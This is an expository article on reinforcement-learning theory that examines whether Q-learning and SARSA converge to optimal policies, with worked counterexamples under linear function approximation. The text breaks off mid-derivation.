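# Do temporal-difference control methods converge to the optimal policy?

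## The question and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions by trying actions and observing the rewards that follow. Temporal-difference methods, which are among its oldest tools, keep an estimate of future reward. After every step, they move this estimate towards a slightly better-informed one, which is the reward just received plus the estimate for the program's new situation. Sutton (1988) gave the first formal results about these methods, for prediction.

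Control is the harder task of finding the best way to act. Temporal-difference control methods, of which Q-learning and SARSA are the best known, estimate the long-run value of each action and favour the action with the highest estimate. Whether this leads to the best behaviour depends mainly on how the program stores its estimates. If it keeps a separate number for every action in every state, both methods find the optimal policy under conditions that theorists had worked out by 2000. Most problems of interest have far too many states for that, so the program uses function approximation, which means it computes its estimates from a limited set of adjustable weights. The guarantees are then weaker, and the methods can diverge, oscillate or settle on a poor policy.

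### States, policies and optimal action values

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the program, or agent, is in some state s, picks an action a, receives a reward r and moves to a next state s′. The probabilities of the reward and the next state depend only on s and a. A discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, makes a reward k steps away count γᵏ times as much as one now. The return is the sum of the discounted rewards.

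A policy is a rule that assigns each state an action, or a probability for each action. The optimal action value Q*(s,a) is the expected discounted return of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Choosing the action with the highest Q* value in each state gives an optimal policy. A policy that chooses actions this way using estimated values, accurate or not, is greedy with respect to those estimates.

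Take a process with two states, A and B, two actions, *stay* and *move*, and γ = 0.9:

| State | Action | Reward | Next state | Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 1 | A | 17.2 |
| A | move | 0 | B | 18 |
| B | stay | 2 | B | 20 |
| B | move | 2.4 | A | 18.6 |

Staying in B forever earns 2 + 0.9·2 + 0.81·2 + … = 20. Moving from A to B earns nothing at first and then 0.9·20 = 18, which is more than the 1 + 0.9·18 = 17.2 from staying in A for one more step before moving. The optimal policy therefore moves in A and stays in B, even though the other action has a larger immediate reward in both states.

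The numbers in the last column satisfy the Bellman optimality equation,

Q*(s,a) = E[ r + γ maxᵦ Q*(s′,b) ],

where E averages over the possible rewards and next states, and the maximum runs over the actions b available in s′. The right-hand side also defines an operation on value functions, the Bellman optimality operator T*, which turns any Q into expected reward plus discounted maximal next value. If T* acts on two different tables, the largest gap between them shrinks to at most γ times its former size. So T* has exactly one fixed point, Q*, and repeated application leads there from any starting table. That calculation needs the transition probabilities and the expected rewards, though, and a learning agent starts with neither.

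### The update rules

The simplest temporal-difference method, TD(0), does policy evaluation: it learns the values V(s) of one fixed policy. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, it makes the change

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ].

The bracket is the temporal-difference error, and the step size α sets how much of it to correct. The two control methods apply the same idea to actions:

SARSA: Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

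Q-learning: Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ maxᵦ Q(s′,b) − Q(s,a) ]

In SARSA, a′ is the action the agent actually takes next. Q-learning instead uses the action with the highest current estimate, whatever the agent does. Suppose that in the example the estimates so far are 5 for moving in A, 10 for staying in B and 4 for moving in B. The agent moves from A to B and then, to explore, moves again. With α = 0.5, Q-learning raises the estimate for moving in A from 5 to 7, because its target is 0.9·10 = 9. SARSA's target is 0.9·4 = 3.6, so it lowers the same estimate from 5 to 4.3.

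An agent has to explore, or it will never find out what the neglected actions are worth. In ε-greedy exploration, a common scheme, the agent takes a random action with probability ε and the greedy one otherwise. SARSA's estimates include the reward lost through these random actions, and that can change which action is best. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, give a three-state example with γ = 0.9. Without exploration, one action is worth 75.8 and another 74.9. If the agent explores half the time, the first is worth 58.6 and the second 58.8, because a random choice in a later state can lose a lot of reward.

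SARSA is therefore on-policy, meaning that it learns about the policy that generates its data. Q-learning is off-policy. Its behaviour policy generates the data, but it learns about the greedy policy, which is called its target policy. The behaviour policy may be fixed in advance, which Mehta and Meyn (2026) call "oblivious" in *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning*, or it may change with the estimates, as in ε-greedy exploration. This choice hardly matters for Q-learning with a table, but it matters a great deal with features.

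Linear function approximation replaces the table by Q(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a), where φ(s,a) is a given list of numerical features and θ a list of weights. The update becomes

θ ← θ + α δ φ(s,a),

with δ the same temporal-difference error as before. (TD(0) uses features of the state alone.) Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro (2008), in *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, obtain the rule for Q-learning from the tabular one by moving θ along the gradient of Q(s,a), which for a linear function is just φ(s,a). The textbook chapter *RL with Generalization* presents the SARSA version as a step of linear regression, with r + γQ(s′,a′) as the data point. The catch is that this data point itself depends on θ, so it moves with every update.

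A table is the special case in which each state-action pair has its own feature. Otherwise, pairs share weights, so correcting one estimate changes others. *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration* (Gopalan and Thoppe, 2022) describes both control methods with one rule, which draws a′ from an ε′-greedy policy. Setting ε′ to 0 gives Q-learning, and setting it to the agent's own ε gives SARSA.

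### What holds for tables

*Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) proved the classical result that tabular Q-learning converges to Q* with probability 1 in a finite process with bounded rewards, provided two conditions hold. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, and the step sizes for each state-action pair must have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. A step size of 1/(n+1) on the nth visit meets the second condition. The infinite sum lets the estimates correct any initial error, and the finite sum of squares damps the noise.

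Their proof uses a card game. The deck has one card for each experience, stacked in order. To take action a in state s, a player searches down from the top for a card with that pair and replays it with probability equal to its step size; otherwise, the player keeps searching. The Q-learning estimates after n steps are exactly the optimal values of this game with the first n cards, and as the deck grows, the game increasingly resembles the real process.

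If the value estimates converge to the optimal values, the greedy policy eventually becomes optimal and stays so. In the example, the smallest gap between the best and second-best actions is in state A, where their values are 18 and 17.2. The greedy policy is therefore optimal whenever every estimate is less than 0.4 from its true value, and convergence guarantees that this holds from some point on. The agent doesn't have to follow a good policy while it learns, and could choose actions uniformly at random.

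SARSA needs further conditions to converge because it learns the values of the policy it follows. Singh and colleagues proved convergence for policies that are "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration". Such a policy tries every action infinitely often in every state it keeps visiting, while the probability of a non-greedy action goes to zero. An ε-greedy policy meets both requirements if ε is c/n(s), where n(s) counts the visits to state s and c lies between 0 and 1. Over repeated visits to s, the probabilities of choosing any given action then sum to at least a multiple of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite, while ε goes to zero. With such a policy, the same step-size conditions, rewards of finite variance and a process in which every state is reachable from every other, SARSA's estimates converge to Q* and its behaviour converges to an optimal policy.

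The argument splits the SARSA update into the Q-learning update and a remainder, γ[Q(s′,a′) − maxᵦ Q(s′,b)]. The remainder is zero whenever a′ is greedy, so its expected value goes to zero as exploration does. This works only if the estimates stay bounded, which Singh and colleagues ensure by bounding them between two convergent Q-learning processes, one using the usual maximum and the other a minimum. If ε stays constant, tabular SARSA still converges, but to the best policy among those that explore at that fixed rate.

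All of this depends on the table. Watkins and Dayan themselves cautioned that Q-learning "may not converge correctly for other representations".

### Five things that "it converges" can mean

With a table, convergence delivers everything one could ask for. With features, the word can stand for any of five claims:

1. The weights stay bounded.
2. The weights converge.
3. The limit solves a stated equation.
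4. That equation has only one solution.
5. The greedy policy at the solution is optimal or, where the features cannot express an optimal policy, the best they allow.

The second claim implies the first, but not vice versa, because weights can keep changing forever within a bounded region, as they may for SARSA with linear features.

For linear Q-learning, the equation in the third claim is the projected Bellman equation, Q = ΠT*Q. Even if Q is a weighted sum of the features, T*Q usually is not, so the projection Π replaces it with the nearest function that is, measured by squared error with each state-action pair weighted by its frequency in the data. *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) proves that the average Q-learning update is zero exactly at the solutions of this equation, provided no feature is redundant. So if the behaviour policy is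 fixed and the weights converge, the third claim also holds. But the existence of a solution does not guarantee convergence. The paper notes that repeatedly computing ΠT*Q has the same fixed points as the averaged Q-learning update, yet the two procedures can differ in whether they converge.

Recent theorems for Q-learning often prove only some of the relevant claims. Mehta and Meyn report that, for one form of softmax exploration, which gives higher probabilities to actions with higher estimated values, earlier work had proved that the weights stay bounded and that a solution exists, but had not proved uniqueness or convergence. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) reports in its survey of related work that a later result gave a rate of convergence, but only to a bounded set rather than to a particular solution.

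The fifth claim can fail in the two-state process even when the other four hold. Suppose two weights, one for each action, replace the table, so that staying has the same estimated value in A as in B, and so does moving. Apart from ties, a greedy policy must then choose the same action in both states. Always staying is worth 10 from A and 20 from B, while always moving is worth about 11.4 from A and 12.6 from B. If the process is equally likely to start in either state, always staying is better, with an average value of 15 compared with about 12 for always moving.

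Suppose Q-learning learns from data generated by a fixed behaviour policy. The maximal next value is the larger of the two weights in every state, so it adds the same amount to both actions' targets. Which action gets the higher value therefore depends only on the average immediate reward of each action in the data. If the behaviour policy chooses both actions with equal probability in each state, the average reward is 1.5 for staying and 1.2 for moving. The solution is then 15 for staying and 14.7 for moving, so the greedy policy correctly stays.

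Suppose the behaviour policy stays in A nine times out of ten and tosses the coin only in B. The agent then spends five-sixths of its time in A, where staying gives a reward of just 1, so the average reward for staying drops to 1.1. The average for moving is still 1.2. The solution becomes 11.9 for staying and 12 for moving, so the greedy policy always moves, even though always staying is better. Staying is still narrowly better if the two states are weighted by the time the agent spends in them (11.67 to 11.58).

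The weights in this example stay bounded and converge to the only solution of the projected Bellman equation. If the samples are independent draws from the behaviour policy's long-run distribution, the example is tabular Q-learning on a problem with a single state, and the theorem of Watkins and Dayan applies. Mehta and Meyn call convergence theory "of limited value" if one cannot assess the performance of the resulting policy, and this example supports their point. The following sections therefore grade each algorithm and example on all five claims.

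### An open question since 1999

Melo and colleagues describe the convergence of Q-learning with function approximation as a long-standing open question, and cite a list of open theoretical questions in reinforcement learning that Richard Sutton published in 1999. The first problem on the list concerns SARSA with linear features and ε-greedy exploration. In a passage that Gopalan and Thoppe quote, Sutton observes that the weights have no fixed point in expected value but do not diverge, and that "they seem to chatter in the neighborhood of a good policy". He asks whether theory can characterise such a solution and what it can guarantee about the solution's quality. The first claim therefore seemed to hold and the second to fail, which left a version of the fifth as the real question. Gopalan and Thoppe offer a framework for describing where the weights end up, but some of the outcomes they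 find correspond to suboptimal policies.

Other work changed the algorithm. *Toward Off-Policy Learning Control with Function Approximation* (Maei, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2010) introduced Greedy-GQ, a gradient method for minimising the projected Bellman error J, the squared distance between Q and ΠT*Q. Maei and colleagues proved that its weights stay bounded and approach the stationary points of J. They acknowledged that the algorithm might end in a local optimum, which could make it hard to derive performance bounds for the resulting policy. Avoiding local optima would still not guarantee the optimal policy. In the two-state example, J is zero at the solution that always moves, so even a method that reliably found the global optimum would return the worse policy.

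## Why the convergence proof for policy evaluation fails for control

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that linear TD(0) converges with probability 1 if the agent follows the policy whose values it is learning. Q-learning's update differs from TD(0)'s mainly in the maximum over next actions, but that maximum invalidates most of the proof's few steps.

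### The proof for a fixed policy

A fixed policy determines a matrix P of transition probabilities between states. If the agent follows the policy for long enough, the share of time it spends in each state s settles at some d(s). These shares form the stationary distribution, which one more step leaves unchanged: Σₛ d(s)P(s′|s) = d(s′). The proof uses a norm on value functions that weights each state by d(s), ‖V‖² = Σₛ d(s)V(s)².

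Multiplying by P cannot increase this norm. The vector PV holds, for each state, the average of V over the possible next states. Since the square of an average is at most the average of the squares,

‖PV‖² ≤ Σₛ d(s) Σₛ′ P(s′|s)V(s′)² = Σₛ′ d(s′)V(s′)² = ‖V‖².

The first equality holds because d is stationary, and the rest of the argument depends on that equality. The Bellman operator for a fixed policy is TV = r + γPV, where r is the expected rewards. For any two value functions V and W, TV − TW = γP(V − W), so applying T shrinks the distance between them to at most γ times what it was.

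The projection Π uses the same norm, so the part of a value function that it removes is perpendicular to the part it keeps. By Pythagoras's theorem, ‖V‖² = ‖ΠV‖² + ‖V − ΠV‖², so Π does not expand the norm either. ΠT is therefore a contraction with factor γ and has exactly one fixed point. If no feature is redundant, exactly one weight vector θ* produces that fixed point.

It remains to show that TD(0) finds θ*. Its mean dynamics, the differential equation that describes the average update, are

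dθ/dt = b − Aθ, with A = ΦᵀD(I − γP)Φ and b = ΦᵀDr.

Here each row of Φ holds the features of one state, and D is a diagonal matrix with d on its diagonal. For any nonzero weight vector x, with V = Φx, the quantity xᵀAx equals ‖V‖² minus γ times the weighted inner product of V and PV. That inner product is at most ‖V‖·‖PV‖, which is at most ‖V‖². Hence

xᵀAx ≥ (1 − γ)‖V‖² > 0,

which is what it means for A to be positive definite. The squared distance from θ to θ* falls at the rate 2(θ − θ*)ᵀA(θ − θ*), so the mean dynamics reach θ* from any starting point. A standard theorem on stochastic approximation extends this to the noisy updates, under the same step-size conditions as for a table. In a finite process, the only other requirements are that every state is reachable from every other and that the features are not redundant.

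Bhandari, Russo and Singal (2018), in *A Finite Time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning With Linear Function Approximation*, use the inequality for A to bound the speed of convergence. They also explain that TD(0) resembles gradient descent, but its average update is not the gradient of any fixed objective, because A is generally not symmetric and a matrix of second derivatives always is. The form of the update therefore doesn't guarantee that an average step reduces any error function, so the proof has to use the contraction to show that the error shrinks.

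The limit is not usually the best fit the features allow, but it cannot be much worse. If v denotes the true values of the policy, then

‖Φθ* − v‖ ≤ ‖Πv − v‖ / √(1 − γ²).

The squared error on the left is the sum of the squared distance from Φθ* to Πv and the squared error of the best fit. Since Φθ* = ΠTΦθ* and Πv = ΠTv, the contraction makes the first part at most γ² times the whole, and rearranging gives the bound. For γ = 0.9, the error is at most 2.3 times the smallest possible. The main theorem of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy has the weaker factor 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9, and a footnote gives the tighter one.

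The theorem also covers TD(λ), a family of methods that blend the one-step target with targets that use more observed rewards before using an estimate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the contraction factor as γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γλ). This factor falls from γ at λ = 0 to zero at λ = 1, where the targets use only observed rewards.

For policy evaluation, the weights stay bounded and converge to the only solution of a known equation. There is no greedy policy to judge, so the quality of the result is measured by a bound on the error in the values.

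### The distribution of the data

By 1997 researchers had also published examples in which temporal-difference learning diverges with linear features. Following a suggestion by Sutton, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy attributed the divergence to how often each state was updated, which did not match how often the policy would visit it.

Sutton, Mahmood and White (2015), in *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning*, discuss the simplest case. There are two states and a single feature, equal to 1 in the first state and 2 in the second, so the estimated values are θ and 2θ. All rewards are zero, and θ = 0 is exactly right. A move from the first state to the second changes θ by α(γ·2θ − θ), which amounts to

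θ ← [1 + α(2γ − 1)] θ.

If the agent updates only from the first state, θ grows without limit whenever γ is above 1/2. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, each update multiplies θ by 1.08, so a starting value of 10 reaches about 22,000 after 100 updates. A smaller step size only slows the growth.

An agent that follows its policy cannot repeat this one transition forever, since it has to leave the second state before it can enter it again. Suppose the policy moves to the second state and stays there. With γ = 0.9, the target in the second state is 1.8θ, less than the estimate of 2θ, so updates there pull θ back towards zero. If a fraction p of the updates come from the first state, A is the single number

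A = −0.8p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 − 1.2p.

The weight θ converges if p is below one third and diverges if it is above. An agent that follows the target policy has p = 0 in the long run. Sutton and colleagues use a behaviour policy under which both states are equally likely to come next. They correct for the difference by discarding the moves that the target policy would not make and doubling the updates from the rest. This corrects the action probabilities, but the agent still spends half its time in the first state, so p = 0.5, A = −0.2 and θ diverges.

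Any fixed target policy has a margin like the one in this example: *Emphatic Algorithms for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that TD(0) remains stable if the distribution of the data is close enough to the policy's own. But Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that for any sampling frequencies fixed in advance, there is a process with a single feature on which TD(0) diverges if γ is high enough.

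### Two norms that do not match

Replacing state values with action values does not break the proof. *An Improved Finite-time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2024) shows that the Bellman operator for a fixed policy is still a contraction with factor γ if the norm weights each state-action pair by how often it occurs under that policy. The proof fails when the operator takes the maximum over actions instead of following a fixed policy.

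The operator T* does contract, but in the maximum norm, which is a function's largest absolute entry. The projection never increases the weighted norm, but it can increase the maximum norm. For example, if a single state has two equally frequent actions with features 1 and 2, the function that assigns 1 to both actions has the projection (0.6, 1.2). The projection lowers the weighted norm from 1 to about 0.95 but raises the maximum norm from 1 to 1.2.

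*Factored Value Iteration Converges* (2008) identifies the same obstacle for value iteration with a least-squares fit. Projecting in another norm does not solve the problem in general. *Contraction-Aligned Analysis of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization with Weighted Lp-Norm* (2026) cites a theorem that only norms derived from an inner product, such as the weighted norm, guarantee that projections onto closed convex sets never expand distances. With a table, the projection Π changes nothing, so the problem disappears. Some other choices of features also avoid it.

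Part of the old argument survives if the data come from the stationary distribution of a fixed behaviour policy π. Let Δ be the difference between two action-value functions Q₁ and Q₂. The same averaging step as before gives

‖T*Q₁ − T*Q₂‖² ≤ γ² Σₛ′ d(s′) maxᵦ Δ(s′,b)².

In the fixed-policy proof, the last factor was an average over the actions that the policy takes, and the sum was exactly ‖Δ‖². Now it is a maximum, and the action that attains it may be one that π seldom chooses. The maximum is at most the average under π divided by the smallest action probability:

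maxᵦ Δ(s′,b)² ≤ Σᵦ π(b|s′)Δ(s′,b)² / min π(a|s).

Since Π does not expand the weighted norm, ΠT* has a factor of at most

γ / √(min π(a|s)).

With two equally likely actions, this is below 1 only if γ is below about 0.707, and with four only if γ is below 0.5. Uneven probabilities lower the limit on γ, to 0.22 if the agent takes one of two actions 5% of the time. No behaviour policy can raise the limit above 0.707 as long as some state offers a choice, because the smallest probability is then at most one half. Practical discount factors, often 0.9 or more, exceed this limit.

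A cruder derivation uses the maximum norm, as *An Approximate Policy Iteration Viewpoint of Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) does for a related operator. It proves a contraction only when γ is below the square root of the smallest weight of any state-action pair. With 100 equally common states and two equally likely actions, γ would have to be below 0.071. *Multi-Bellman operator for convergence of Q-learning with linear function approximation* (2023) avoids this restriction by applying T* n times before each projection. The projection can still expand distances by a fixed factor, but the n applications of T* shrink them by a factor of γⁿ, so the combined operator is a contraction for large enough n. However, the equation to solve becomes Q = Π(T*)ⁿQ instead of Q = ΠT*Q.

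The bound is sufficient but not necessary, so ΠT* may still be a contraction when γ exceeds 0.707. In the one-state example with zero rewards, ΠT* multiplies any positive θ by 1.2γ, so it contracts up to γ = 0.833 and expands beyond that. At γ = 0.9, it therefore lacks the contraction property that the proof relied on.

### A matrix that depends on the weights

The mean dynamics also change, because in Q-learning the P in A describes the greedy policy, which depends on θ. Within a greedy region (a set of weights that share one greedy policy), A is constant and the dynamics are linear, but A changes at the border between regions. The D in A still comes from the behaviour policy, so the data usually have the wrong distribution for the policy that Q-learning is evaluating.

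The one-state example has two greedy regions. The estimated values are θ and 2θ, so the second action is greedy if θ is positive and the first if it is negative. With γ = 0.9 and both actions equally likely, A is −0.2 for positive weights, as in the off-policy example above, and 1.15 for negative ones. Suppose that the second action always earns zero and the first earns a fixed reward:

| Reward of first action | Solutions of Q = ΠT*Q | Behaviour of θ | Greedy policy |
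|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | grows without limit from any start | second action, the worse one |
| 0 | θ = 0 | returns to 0 from below, grows without limit from above | either action is optimal |
| −1 | θ = −0.43 and θ = 2.5 | goes to −0.43 from any start below 2.5, grows without limit from above | first action, the worse one, at −0.43; second action, the better one, above 2.5 |

The projected Bellman equation can thus have no solution or two, even with a single state and a single weight. *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* notes that, in general, a solution need not exist or be unique. In the last row, the weight that converges gives a worse policy than the weight that diverges.

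If the behaviour policy also changes with the estimates, D depends on θ too. Under ε-greedy exploration, D changes in jumps, because an arbitrarily small change in θ can alter which action is greedy. If the first action earns 1 and the second −1, and the agent chooses randomly 10% of the time, the average update is −1.85 − 0.34θ for positive θ and 0.85 − 0.205θ for negative θ. A is positive in both regions, and the update always pushes θ towards zero. But zero is not a solution, because the average update jumps from positive to negative there without equalling zero.

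Lim and Lee (2025) prove in *Understanding the theoretical properties of projected Bellman equation, linear Q-learning* that a solution exists if the behaviour and target policies vary continuously with θ and A meets a dominance condition. In each row of A, the diagonal entry must exceed the sum of the absolute values of the others by at least a fixed positive margin for all θ. With one weight, this means that A stays above some positive number. They also construct a one-state problem with rewards 0.5 and 0.48 and γ = 0.99, in which both policies are ε-greedy and so can jump as θ changes. This problem meets the dominance condition, but it has no solution, one or several, depending on ε.

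Tsitsiklis and Van Roy stated that their analysis does not cover greedy policies that change during learning. If the policy eventually settles, the fixed-policy theorem applies from then on, but they pointed to examples in which the policy never settles.

Using longer targets does not remove the problem. For a fixed policy, TD(1) is true gradient descent on an error function, so it does not need the contraction argument. But *The Divergence of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Value-Iteration and Function Approximation* (Fairbank and Alonso, 2012) shows that both TD(1) and its SARSA counterpart can diverge under a greedy policy. In the paper's example, an agent starts at zero on a line and makes two moves. Each move has a penalty proportional to its square, and the final position has a penalty equal to its square, so the best choice is not to move. As the weights grow, so do the greedy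 moves and the penalties from which the agent learns. This kind of divergence needs unbounded actions and rewards, because with finitely many actions and bounded rewards, the observed returns would be bounded too.

### What gradient methods repaired

Off-policy evaluation has the wrong D but a fixed target policy, and this turned out to be the easier difficulty. Sutton, Szepesvári and Maei, in *A Convergent O(n) Algorithm for Off-policy Temporal-difference Learning* (2008), introduced gradient temporal-difference learning, or GTD. TD(0) moves along its average update, b − Aθ. GTD instead reduces the squared length of that update,

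‖b − Aθ‖².

This is a convex quadratic in θ whatever the signs in A, because its matrix of second derivatives is 2AᵀA. If A is invertible, its only minimum is where Aθ = b, which is the solution TD(0) would reach if it converged. The direction of descent is Aᵀ(b − Aθ), up to a factor of 2. In the two-state example with p = 1/2, where A = −0.2 and b = 0, the average TD(0) update is 0.2θ, which points away from the solution. Multiplying this update by A gives −0.04θ, which points towards the solution.

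A learning agent can't compute this direction from one sample, because it is a product of two averages, and using the same sample for both biases the result. GTD therefore keeps a second weight vector u as a running estimate of the average update:

u ← u + β(δφ − u)

θ ← θ + α(φ − γφ′)(φ·u)

Here φ and φ′ are the features of the current and next states, and β is a second step size. The computation per step grows only linearly with the number of weights. If the samples are independent with bounded variance, the step sizes are suitable, and A is invertible, the weights converge to the TD solution with probability 1, whichever policy generated the data.

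Later gradient methods minimise the projected Bellman error, which for a fixed policy is

J(θ) = (b − Aθ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (b − Aθ),

where C is the average of φφᵀ. Maei, Szepesvári and colleagues, in *Convergent Temporal-Difference Learning with Arbitrary Smooth Function Approximation* (2009), describe two such methods from the same year, GTD2 and TDC. TDC makes the ordinary TD(0) update and subtracts a correction, αγφ′(φ·w), where w is a second weight vector that learns to predict the TD error from the features. Both have the same solution as GTD.

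Convergence alone does not restore the error bound, because the proof of the bound relied on the contraction. In the two-state example, suppose the move out of the first state earns a reward of 1, so the true values are 1 and 0. If 34% of the updates come from the first state, A is −0.008 and b is 0.34. TD(0) then diverges, whereas a gradient method converges to θ = −42.5 and estimates the two values as −42.5 and −85.

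Another repair is to reweight the updates. Sutton, Mahmood and White's emphatic TD(0) weights each state by the discounted number of visits the target policy would make to it, starting from the behaviour policy's distribution. In the coin-toss version of the two-state example, the weights are 0.5 for the first state and 9.5 for the second. The first state's share is therefore 5%, well below one third, and A rises to 3.4.

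These methods rely on a fixed target policy. In policy evaluation, A "does not depend on θ" (2008 paper on GTD), so the objective J is quadratic. Greedy-GQ does gradient descent on J with a greedy target policy. J is then a separate quadratic in each region of θ where the greedy policy stays the same, and the pieces need not join into a convex function. In the one-state example where the first action earns −1, J is zero at θ = −0.43 and at θ = 2.5 but rises to 0.1 in between, which is impossible for a convex function.

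## Q-learning on data from a fixed behaviour policy

If the behaviour policy never changes, the data distribution stays fixed and only the greedy policy in the targets varies with θ. The weights can still diverge, as Baird's counterexample showed in 1995. Convergence does not guarantee a good policy, because Q-learning can converge to the worst policy from every starting point even when the features can express the optimal one.

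### One state, two actions and one weight

Take the earlier one-state example with two equally likely actions, but change the second action's feature from 2 to 3, so that the estimated values are θ and 3θ. The second action is still the greedy one for positive θ and the first for negative θ. Averaging the Q-learning update over the two actions gives

½·1·[r₁ + γ max(θ, 3θ) − θ] + ½·3·[r₂ + γ max(θ, 3θ) − 3θ] = b + 2γ max(θ, 3θ) − 5θ,

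where b = r₁/2 + 3r₂/2. For positive θ this equals b + (6γ − 5)θ, and for negative θ it equals b − (5 − 2γ)θ. The table shows what the average update does for two pairs of rewards and two discount factors.

| Rewards | γ | Solutions of Q = ΠT*Q | Behaviour of θ | Return of the greedy policy | Best return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4, 0 | 0.9 | −0.625 and 5 | goes to −0.625 from any start below 5, grows without limit from above | −40 at −0.625; 0 at 5 and above | 0 |
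| 4, 0 | 0.9 | none | grows without limit from any start | 0 once θ is positive | 40 |
| −4, 0 | 0.8 | −0.588 | goes to −0.588 from any start | −20 | 0 |
| 4, 0 | 0.8 | 10 | goes to 10 from any start | 0 | 20 |

In the first row, the solution θ = 5 encodes the optimal policy, but its estimates of 5 and 15 are far from the true optimal values of −4 and 0. It is a solution because the maximal next value of 15 adds 13.5 to both targets, which become 9.5 and 13.5, and the best fit to these targets is again θ = 5. The average update is −2 + 0.4θ for positive θ, so it moves any weight near 5 further away. Even an agent that started at exactly 5 would not stay there, because each sample of the first action raises θ by 4.5α and each sample of the second lowers it by the same amount.

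The third row is more troubling, because the weight stays bounded and converges to the only solution. That limit encodes the worst policy, even though every positive θ encodes the optimal one. This happens because the actions share the weight. The first action's reward of −4 pushes θ below zero, which lowers the second action's estimate three times as much as the first's.

A more accurate fit to the true optimal values would not produce the optimal policy. The least-squares fit is θ = −0.4, which also encodes the worst policy. Its root-mean-square error is 2.68, compared with 2.72 at the Q-learning limit. Every weight that encodes the optimal policy is positive, and any positive θ has an error above 2.82.

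For γ below 5/6, the sign of b alone determines the limiting policy. That policy chooses the second action if r₁ + 3r₂ is positive, but the second action is better if r₂ exceeds r₁. Raising both rewards by 4, from (−4, 0) to (0, 4), adds the same amount to the return of every policy, so it does not change how the policies rank. With γ = 0.8, however, the limit moves from −0.588 to 30, and Q-learning now finds the optimal policy.

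Choosing a different fixed behaviour policy does not remove the bad solution. Suppose the rewards are −4 and 0 and the agent takes the second action with probability p. Then b = −4(1 − p), which is negative for any p below 1, and there is always a stable solution with negative θ. A positive solution exists only if

1 + 8p < 3γ(1 + 2p).

With γ = 0.9, this requires p to be below about 0.65. If the agent takes the better action more often than that, no solution encodes the optimal policy, and Q-learning converges to the worst policy from every starting point.

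### How many solutions one weight allows

The example is an instance of a general result. Mehta and Meyn consider any problem with two actions, a single non-negative feature and a fixed behaviour policy whose data settle into a unique long-run distribution. Let R be the average of φ², and let R₊ be the average product of the current feature and the largest feature available in the next state. In terms of rewards, there are three cases:

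- If γR₊ < R, there is one solution, and the mean dynamics reach it from any start.
- If γR₊ > R and the average of φr is negative, there are two solutions. The negative one is stable and the positive one is not.
- If γR₊ > R and the average of φr is positive, there is no solution.

Only positive weights can cause instability. When θ is negative, the greedy action has the smallest feature. The average product of the current feature and that smallest feature is at most the average product of successive features in the data, which cannot exceed R, so the coefficient A is positive. When θ is positive, the greedy action has the largest feature, and the data may contain that action too rarely to balance its effect on the targets. In the one-state example, R is 5 and R₊ is 6, so the border between stability and instability is at γ = 5/6.

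Mehta and Meyn state the result for costs instead of rewards, which reverses the signs. The printed proposition also mistakenly swaps the sign conditions for two solutions and for none, as one can check from the paper's formula for the average update.

They illustrate the cases with a state that drifts randomly along a line, whatever the agent does. The cost is the square of the state, plus a fixed charge w if the agent takes the second action. The discount factor is 0.9, and the agent chooses each of the two actions with equal probability. With one pair of smooth features, there are two solutions when w is 10 and none when w is −10. Q-learning can therefore fail even on a problem that requires no planning, where the best policy is to avoid the second action if w is positive and always take it if w is negative.

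### A condition that was too weak

Theorists have looked for conditions on the features and the data that rule out such failures. In *Convergence of Q-learning with linear function approximation* (2007), Melo and Ribeiro stated that Q-learning converges with probability 1 if the features are not redundant and their absolute values sum to at most 1 for every state-action pair. They considered the bound on the sum mild because scaling the features down can always satisfy it.

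The theorem is false as stated. Scaling every feature by the same factor does not change which functions the features can represent, so it cannot change whether the projected Bellman equation has a solution. Scaling the features of the one-state example to 1/3 and 1 meets the theorem's condition, but with rewards of 4 and 0 and γ = 0.9, the equation still has no solution and the weight still grows without limit. The bound on the features ensures that no estimated value changes by more than the largest change in a weight, but it does not limit how far the projection then moves the weights. In this example, raising both targets by 1 raises the fitted weight by 1.2.

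Melo and Ribeiro also tested Q-learning on a simulated robot that had to reach one corner of a square room. They used three sets of features: a grid, four sloping planes and four bell-shaped functions. After 20,000 learning steps, the average discounted rewards were 8.47, 8.22 and 8.55. Q-learning can thus work well with features, but the theorem fails for other feature sets, and testing only these three benign ones could not reveal that.

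### Comparing the data with every greedy policy

Melo and colleagues gave a stronger condition in 2008 and corrected it in a revised version of November 2026. Let Σ be the average of φφᵀ over the data. Let Σ*(θ) be the same average over the same states, but with the greedy action for θ in place of the action the agent took. The corrected condition is that, for some η > 0 and all θ,

Σ ≥ 2(1 + η)γ² Σ*(θ).

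The inequality means that vᵀΣv is at least 2(1 + η)γ² times vᵀΣ*(θ)v for every vector v and every θ. The data must therefore cover every direction of weight space well enough relative to the actions each possible greedy policy would choose.

The proof follows the mean dynamics from two starting points and tracks the difference x between the two weight vectors. The estimates in the data reduce the squared length of x at the rate 2xᵀΣx. The maximal next values can increase it. In each state, however, the gap between the two maxima lies between two numbers: the gap in value for the action that is greedy under the first weight vector, and the gap for the action that is greedy under the second. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the increase is then at most

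2γ √(2 · xᵀΣx · xᵀΣ*x),

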